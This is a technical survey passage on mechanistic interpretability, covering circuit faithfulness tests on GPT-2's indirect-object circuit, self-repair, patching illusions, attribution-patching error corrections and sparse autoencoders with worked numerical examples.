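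Circuit faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit is left intact. The full model's average score, F(M), was 3.56, and the circuit's, F(C), differed from it by 0.46, or 13 per cent, so the circuit kept 87 per cent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that because these scores are averages, errors in opposite directions on different sentences can cancel.

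A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. If two separate routes lead to the answer and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires the circuit C and the model M to perform similarly, as measured by F, when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small, where ∖K means "with K removed". If K contains the entire route we found, the circuit fails but the model still answers by the other route, and the large difference reveals the omission.

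The circuit's 26 heads have too many subsets to test them all. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. But a search that added heads to K one by one, each time choosing the head that widened the gap most, produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete in a way that its discoverers could not explain, since the sets found by this search mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

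The minimality criterion requires every head in the circuit to be necessary. For each head v, there should be some set K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, meaning that removing v has a large effect once K has been removed. With the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 7.9 lowered the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Every head in the circuit had an effect of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, though some backup heads only just reached that.

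A circuit can be faithful to the model and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backups, the negative name movers and a few less clear heads. Its gap to the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But removing heads at random was enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete, while only the targeted search showed this for the full circuit.

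Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when the correct name is repeated too. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model rated the wrong name, "John", as more likely 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

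### What carried over from the analysis of attention

The analysis of this circuit uses the ideas of the 2021 framework. Its units are heads, and the name movers are tested by examining an OV circuit almost as Elhage and colleagues did, but starting from the state after the first MLP instead of the raw embedding. All three kinds of composition appear. The previous token heads affect the induction heads' keys, the induction and duplicate token heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. In the two-layer model, only composition through keys had mattered much.

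Patching added a causal test of each link in the circuit, in a model whose MLPs rule out path expansion. It also revealed a role for the two main induction heads that could not have been inferred from their usual behaviour. These heads perform induction on repeated random tokens, but in this circuit the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output mainly as a pointer to the first "John".

Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout and did not explain what they do. Ablating the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating all the others together had a similar effect, although removing any one of them made little difference. The circuit describes how information moves between positions and mostly omits what happens to it at each position. The researchers also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Patching had shown which inputs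 matter to a head, but not the QK circuit's matching rule.

### How researchers use the circuit now

GPT-2 small is very different from current models, and researchers now use the circuit mainly as a test case for methods. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it for an audit of learned features because the model gets about a fifth of the study's prompts wrong, each answer is a single token, and there are published findings to compare with. Re-analyses have revised parts of the original account.

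Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, included the task with 40,000 new sentences and four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They define faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (model − empty)

Each term is a logit difference, and "empty" is the model with every part ablated. The formula is the same as for the normalised patching effect, but with a whole circuit in place of one state. A circuit without the negative heads can score above 1, which is good if the aim is to find what helps performance but bad if the aim is to describe the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two numbers, each calculated over circuits of many sizes. The first measures how well the circuits perform, and the second measures how far they depart from the full model in either direction.

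The circuit is now too well known to be a reliable test of AI interpretability agents, because an agent that "discovers" it may simply be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit from the literature. The answer names the main classes of heads but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as directly lowering the wrong name's logit, when they actually act on the name movers' attention.

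## Where patching misleads, and what its fast approximations lose

In GPT-2 small, backup heads take over when the name movers are removed, so someone who started with that ablation could have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Researchers later found the same problem in larger models and on ordinary text, and found several other ways that patching experiments can mislead.

### Self-repair

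McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured each layer's importance in two ways, using a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is the change in that logit when its output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it ought to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output also disturbs everything that depends on the layer.

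Later layers were compensating. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than in the intact model. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

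Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads instead of whole layers, and general text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found it in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it was partial on average and very noisy. For the same head, it could be almost nothing on one token and more than the head's whole contribution on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

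Some of this is an arithmetical side effect. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2 per cent rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution, although no other part has taken over its function. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this effect offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

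They also traced repair to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. But which neurons do the repair varies with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of tokens, so these neurons don't seem to be a dedicated backup system.

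Adjacent layers can also partly cancel each other without any intervention. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, these contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two contributions are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The pattern develops during pretraining, and the later layer's correction changes in strength when researchers scale the earlier layer's output. Removing a layer may therefore also remove an existing correction. This cannot explain all self-repair, since GPT-2 lacks the pattern and still has backup heads.

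Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about self-repair's effect on circuit analysis. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually stay near the top of the ranking even when their importance is greatly underestimated, and finding a circuit only requires deciding which components to include. The analysis can still go wrong for borderline components and on narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete. Rushing and Nanda also noticed that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired, though they call that observation anecdotal.

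### Parts that do not change

Patching also misses any part that has the same activation on both prompts, because replacing one copy with the other changes nothing, however much the model relies on that part. This is why patching between two prompts with different numbers missed the head in GPT-2 small that helps recognise that a number is present.

The same holds for a single direction within an activation. Let v be a vector of length one, and let p_A and p_B be the amounts of v in the activations on prompts A and B. Patching from A into B along v gives

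patched activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) v

If p_A equals p_B, the second term is zero. A second corrupted prompt that varies something else, or an ablation, may reveal the missing part, but no single pair of prompts can reveal everything the model uses.

### The subspace illusion

Researchers patch directions because a head or an MLP layer may hold many features at once. Distributed alignment search, for example, uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, changes the output in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a search can succeed with a direction the model does not use.

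The argument relies on two kinds of direction. A disconnected direction has different values on the two prompts but has no effect on anything later in the model. A dormant direction could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along either one alone does not change the output, but patching along a mixture of them can.

Take an activation with two coordinates, the disconnected one first and the dormant one second. Let it be (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, and let the search choose the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. Then p_A = 1/√2 and p_B = −1/√2, and the patched activation is

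(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch along v set the dormant coordinate to 1, a value it had on neither prompt, so later layers are responding to a signal that the patch created. Replacing the whole activation would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

This illusion can easily arise in MLP layers. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and projects them back to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the residual stream. On the task with Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They also found a direction that does carry the position signal, and confirmed its role with experiments based on prior knowledge of the circuit. They consider patching in the residual stream less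 prone to the illusion.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu and colleagues argued that reasonable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first point is somewhat persuasive because, with so many disconnected dimensions, almost any direction in an MLP's neurons will have a disconnected part, including a direction that the model does use.

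The disagreement is partly about what it means to represent something. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics could also describe a layer containing two representations of the same variable that normally cancel out. They reject this description as implausible because it would apply to nearly every MLP layer between two components that exchange information. Under either description, changing the output by patching a direction is not enough to show that the model ordinarily uses that direction. One warning sign is that patching the direction changes the answer but patching the whole component does not.

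### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that middle-layer MLPs recall facts, then edited facts by changing the weights of one such MLP. The edit adds a rank-one matrix, the product of a column and a row, to those weights so that the MLP outputs a new answer when given the vector for a subject. The success of these edits seemed to confirm that the MLP had stored the original fact.

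Makelov and colleagues summarise Hase and colleagues (2023) as finding that rank-one edits work whether or not the fact is present in the weights being edited. Their own analysis suggests a reason. Patching an MLP along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of its weights, so an edit, like a patch, can work by activating a dormant route to the output. Changing a model's answer about the Space Needle may therefore require only a place where new information can enter the residual stream.

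This means that successful editing is not independent evidence that a fact is stored in a particular layer, though it does not refute causal tracing, which measures where restoring information helps. Edits also often fail to carry over to logically related facts, which would be odd if they had changed the model's only record of the original fact.

### The choice of ablation

A faithfulness score depends on what replaces the parts of the model outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues (2024) found that scores for published circuits change with details of the ablation that researchers often treat as minor. Because the score reflects the ablation method as well as the circuit, two papers that report 87 per cent may not have measured the same thing.

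Rushing and Nanda give one reason why zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero, can mislead. It changes the length of the residual stream more than replacing the output with a state from other text does. They studied one head in Pythia-160M on the 2 per cent of tokens where it contributed most. The final normalisation amplified the remaining logits on all of these tokens after zero ablation, on 98.75 per cent after mean ablation and on 90.66 per cent after replacement from other text. With another head in the last attention layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been helping.

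The result of a patching test also depends on how severe the intervention is. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compressed a small handwritten-digit classifier by keeping the 256 of its 512 hidden units whose activations varied most. Asiaee then swapped internal values between images in both networks and checked whether the two networks' predictions still agreed. They agreed 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, and 69 per cent of the time when that chance was 50 per cent. Mild and severe swaps test different claims about the compressed network, so neither figure is the true one.

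### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 as a stricter test. An ordinary faithfulness test checks whether a set of parts is enough to produce the behaviour. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what each part computes, by replacing that part's activation with one from any other input that is equivalent under the hypothesis.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a head passes on only the position of a repeated name. The test goes as follows:

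1. Take a sentence and note the position of the repeated name.
2. Pick another sentence at random in which the repeated name has the same position, but the names, the place and the object may differ.
3. Replace the head's output with its output on the second sentence.
4. Do the same for the parts that feed the head, choosing new sentences that agree on whatever the hypothesis says each of those parts computes. Parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant get activations from arbitrary sentences.
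5. Repeat over many sentences and compare the model's performance with its normal level.

If performance falls, the activations carried information the hypothesis left out. A head that also passes on the name itself would fail this test, even though it belongs in the circuit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a related idea to test the induction mechanism.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a hypothesis that treats every detail as relevant allows no replacements and passes automatically. A passing score therefore means little unless the hypothesis is also specific.

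### Several circuits can pass

Even a perfect score would not show that a circuit is the only one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and x₂⊕x₂, where ⊕ is exclusive or (1 if exactly one of the two values is 1). The network combines all six with ⊕. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so everything cancels except one x₂, which is the output.

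The first component alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, meaning that it matches the network on every possible input. The second and fourth components together form another, because x₁⊕(x₁⊕x₂) = x₂. The two circuits share no components, and removing any component from either one makes it fail. The first circuit is smaller, but that is no evidence that the network "really" uses it.

A common search strategy also fails on this example. The search starts from the whole network and removes components one at a time, as long as the output stays the same. It can remove the last component, which is always 0. Removing any other component changes the output, so the search stops with five components when one would be enough.

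Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this problem more systematically in small networks and found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted the same circuit. It is hard to say whether large language models allow as many alternatives, because nobody can list all their possible circuits.

Another approach is to train models whose circuits leave less room for interpretation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. Replacing everything outside a circuit with its average value preserved performance on the task, while ablating only the circuit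 severely harmed performance.

One of these circuits determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so the signal should weaken as the list gets longer. As this account predicts, the full model failed on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction on new inputs is good evidence because it does not depend on a choice of ablation. However, these models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

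### Attribution patching

These problems arise even when researchers run every patch exactly. They often can't do this in a large model, because each component needs its own run. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

Let M be the score of interest, such as the logit difference, and let a component's activation change from a to a + δ between the two prompts. The true patching effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching replaces it with

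estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch as δ · ∇M(a), where δ is the difference between the activations on the two prompts and ∇M(a) is the gradient of the score at the original activation a. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. The estimate is exact if the rest of the network responds linearly. Like patching itself, it assigns no effect to an activation that is the same on both prompts, because δ is then 0.

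A one-dimensional example shows how the gradient estimate can fail. Let f(a) = max(0, a − 1), and let a go from 0 to 3. The true effect is f(3) − f(0) = 2. At a = 0 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is 0 × 3 = 0, which misses the effect. At a = 3 the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 1 × 3 = 3, which is 50% too high.

Averaging the gradient along the path, which is the idea behind integrated gradients, fixes this case. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so its average is 2/3, and 2/3 × 3 = 2. In practice, researchers sample the gradient at a few points. At a = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the gradients are 0, 1 and 1, which again gives exactly 2. Five evenly spaced points (0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7) give 1.8, so the answer depends somewhat on where the samples fall.

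The gradient is also close to zero when softmax gives one position nearly all the attention weight, because a small change in the scores then hardly alters the pattern. A full patch may still move the attention elsewhere.

### Automated circuit search

Conmy and colleagues (2023) developed ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), an algorithm meant to replace much of the manual work of finding a circuit. It treats the model as a graph whose edges connect each component to the later ones that read its output, and it works backwards from the model's output. At each edge, it replaces the edge's value with the one from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output distribution by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge for the rest of the search, and the edges left at the end form the circuit.

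ACDC uses real patches, so it needs at least one run per edge. It is also a greedy search of the kind that gets stuck on the six-component network. Its result also depends on the order of testing. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, the search drops whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

Edge attribution patching, introduced by Syed, Rager and Conmy, replaces those runs with estimates. The score of an edge is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient of the metric at the receiver's input. One backward pass scores every edge, and researchers keep the highest-scoring ones. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several points on a path between the two prompts. It moves the whole model along this path at once, which keeps the amount of compute low, but patching a single component would follow a different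 path.

The integrated-gradients version is also unstable. Méloux and colleagues (2026) analysed its variance and found that the circuits it finds change with the choice of prompts and settings. A circuit from a single run should therefore be treated as one sample, and anyone who reports it ought to repeat the search on fresh prompts.

### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked when a first-order estimate can be trusted. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

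corrected effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. For a large activation, H would be very large, but the formula uses only its product with δ, which one more backward pass can compute.

If f(a) = a³ and a goes from 1 to 3, the true effect is 27 − 1 = 26. The gradient at 1 is 3, so the first-order estimate is 3 × 2 = 6. The second derivative at 1 is 6, which adds ½ × 6 × 2² = 12 and brings the estimate to 18. If we instead take two steps of length 1 and apply the second-order correction to each, we get 6 + 18 = 24. Doubling the number of steps cuts the error to a quarter, from 8 to 2, which is consistent with Zhang and Wang's proof that the bound on the error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

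The correction needs a smooth function. It would not change the estimate for max(0, a − 1) from either end, because the second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink. Taking several steps would help, but only because it samples the gradient at more points, as integrated gradients does.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from the nonlinearity at the patched component, which earlier fixes had focused on. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting neurons with the local value produced errors above 750 per cent, far worse than making no correction.

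They compared the methods by their error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
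| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too costly |

The correction works very well on some tasks and barely helps on others. In Pythia-410M the patch moves the activation so far that a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the error stays above 40 per cent with every method in the table. Integrated gradients does about as well as the five-step correction where there is enough compute to run it, but applying it head by head to an 8-billion-parameter model would take around 25 GPU-days per task.

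These errors can affect whether a head is included in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching understates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. The correction moves it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term, which the first-order estimate omits, divided by the size of that estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large. Because the score contains the term that the one-step correction adds, computing it for every component takes as much computation as correcting them all. It saves work mainly when it is used to select a few components for the multi-step corrections, which take more computation. The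 obvious alternative is to run exact patches on the selected components, which remains the best check on any estimate.

### Statistical and formal guarantees

Circuit papers usually report an average over prompts, and researchers often look at the results while deciding whether to run more. An ordinary confidence interval assumes the sample size was fixed in advance, so stopping when the average looks good makes the result seem more certain than it is.

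Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are valid at every sample size at once. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers, then scores each test between 0 and 1. One way to build the sequence is to imagine, for each possible value of the true average, a gambler who bets against that value as results come in. If the value is right, the gambler is unlikely ever to multiply the starting money twentyfold, so doing so rules the value out with 95 per cent confidence. In Asiaee's experiments, this method needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than a simpler bound because it takes advantage of the scores' low variance.

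Asiaee applied his method to versions of the indirect-object circuit, restoring clean states in corrupted runs. After 102 tests, a circuit of 13 heads was certified to recover at least 90 per cent of the behaviour. A circuit with only the three name movers received the same certificate after 110 tests. Both certificates are valid, but neither shows that the circuit contains the whole mechanism. The name movers are near the end of the computation, so restoring them recovers the answer without restoring the heads that determine which name they copy. The score also counts any recovery above 100 per cent as 100, which hides overshooting. Asiaee is clear that his method reliably measures a stated quantity but cannot establish whether that quantity captures the mechanism.

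Hadad and colleagues try to prove that a circuit is faithful, rather than estimate the probability that it is. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use verification software to bound the difference between their outputs over a continuous region of inputs. In another version, the bound covers every value that the parts outside the circuit could take as the input varies over such a region, so there is no need to choose one ablation. Circuits found by sampling became unfaithful under even tiny perturbations, while the certified ones stayed faithful. So far the experiments cover only standard vision models from the verification literature, which are far smaller than a large language model. A proof of faithfulness also does not make a circuit unique, since both circuits in the six-component network match the full network exactly on every input.

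## Sparse autoencoders: evidence from a learned dictionary of features

A researcher must choose what to swap before running a patching experiment, and usually chooses heads, MLP layers or neurons because they are already separate parts of the architecture. If one of these parts does several unrelated jobs, swapping it disturbs all of them, so even an exact measurement of the total effect is hard to interpret.

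Most MLP neurons and at least some attention heads have several functions, as the first section described. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) also expect the reverse, that many attention functions are stored in superposition across several heads, though they had not demonstrated this.

One possible solution is to train a model without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report trying this, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still had several meanings. To see why, suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally likely contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an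 average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in the first two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

Researchers can instead leave the model unchanged and extract the features afterwards. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary.

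### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be the model's activation vector at one layer and one token position. The encoder computes an activation for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is a learned vector, b_i is a learned constant, and ReLU is the function that sets negative values to zero. The decoder then adds up the features' directions d_i, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector b:

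x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts all of these to minimise the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the features, so it favours reconstructions that use few features. A larger λ gives sparser but less accurate reconstructions. The factor ‖d_i‖ is the length of the feature's direction vector. Without it, halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction vector would halve the penalty and change nothing else.

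The model's weights stay fixed while the autoencoder trains. The training data contain only activations, with no labels and no information about what the model does next.

Recovering a long sparse vector from a shorter one is a known hard problem, and stronger algorithms than an SAE exist for it. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

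### Three features in two dimensions

The earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, also shows where an SAE succeeds and where it fails. Their directions, each of length 1, are:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If the encoder uses the same three directions and all constants are zero, the readings in the table are the dot products of x with these directions. When only one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and the decoder returns exactly x.

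| Active at strength 1 | x | Readings | After ReLU | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the readings when two features are active, but would give a reading of 2 when only one is. When all three are active, they cancel out, so the SAE reconstructs the input perfectly while missing every feature. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right features.

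Sparsity keeps such cases rare. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 1 per cent of the tokens where any feature is active.

Because the three directions add up to zero, the activations (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) produce the same x and therefore have the same reconstruction error. The penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favors the first, which has only one active feature.

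### Shrinkage, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. For a single feature with true strength 1 and activation f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the learned activation is 0.9. Templeton and colleagues believe that this effect, called shrinkage, significantly harmed their SAEs.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the sparsity penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. But every token gets the same number. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that some tokens can use more features than others. They report better reconstructions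 of two small models' activations at the same average sparsity.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) applied JumpReLU to SAEs. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets readings below it to zero and leaves readings above it unchanged. Suppose a feature's reading is 1 when it is active and 0.2 when another feature interferes. An ordinary ReLU keeps both readings. Subtracting 0.2 from every reading removes the false one but reduces the true one to 0.8. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 sets the false reading to 0 and keeps the true one at 1.

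The penalty in a JumpReLU SAE counts the active features and ignores their strengths, which avoids shrinkage. But the count doesn't change when a threshold moves slightly, so the gradient needed to train the threshold is zero. The average loss over all the data does change smoothly, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from the pre-activations that fall close to the threshold.

In a comparison of SAEs with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity. Features from both were about equally interpretable in evaluations by people and language models.

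The choice also matters when researchers want to compute only a few features, because whether one feature is active in a TopK SAE depends on all the others. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used a TopK SAE on GPT-4o with 64 active features per token, then replaced TopK with a JumpReLU threshold for monitoring so that each feature could be computed independently.

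### The first large dictionaries

Two groups published SAEs for language models in autumn 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The dictionaries in their main comparison had twice as many features as the stream had dimensions, which is 1,024 features for Pythia-70M.

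Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, the simplest case that path expansion alone could not handle. They trained SAEs on 8 billion MLP activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely. Replacing the MLP's activations with this SAE's reconstructions preserved 79 per cent of the MLP's contribution to lowering the loss, compared with 94.5 per cent for the largest dictionary.

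It was unclear whether the method would work on a production model. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the layers, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million working features.

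Gao and colleagues reduced this waste the following month, with a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 in which only 7 per cent of the features were dead. Their evaluation also shows that the usual measure of an SAE's quality can overstate it. Substituting the SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Yet the same SAE scored 98.2 per cent on the usual measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 79 per cent in the one-layer model also uses zero as its baseline, though there the zeroing removes only the MLP.

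Even the 34-million-feature dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. A combination of features can sometimes represent a concept that lacks its own, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Still, Templeton and colleagues expected finding all the features in every layer to take much more compute than training the model had.

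### How a feature gets its label

An SAE's features have index numbers but no labels. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists the two usual ways to interpret a feature: finding the inputs that activate it most, and intervening along its decoder direction.

The first usually starts with a person reading text that activates the feature and guessing what the examples have in common. Further prompts can then narrow the guess. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python function and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and invalid inputs, and Templeton and colleagues settled on the description "errors in code".

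Nobody can do this for millions of features, so researchers automate it:

1. Give a language model samples of text with the feature's activations marked.
2. Have it write a short description of what the feature responds to.
3. Give a model only that description and new text, and have it predict the feature's activation on each token.
4. Use the correlation between predicted and actual activations as the feature's score.

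Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features per layer in this way. On average, SAE features scored higher than the stream's raw coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, PCA and ICA. The advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last. Individual scores varied widely. Among the first five features in one dictionary, one for the letter W scored 0.55 and one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

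Many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one if we look just at their strongest activations, so Bricken and colleagues sampled examples from the whole range of activations. One of the researchers rated features and neurons blind, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which meant that he could not form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

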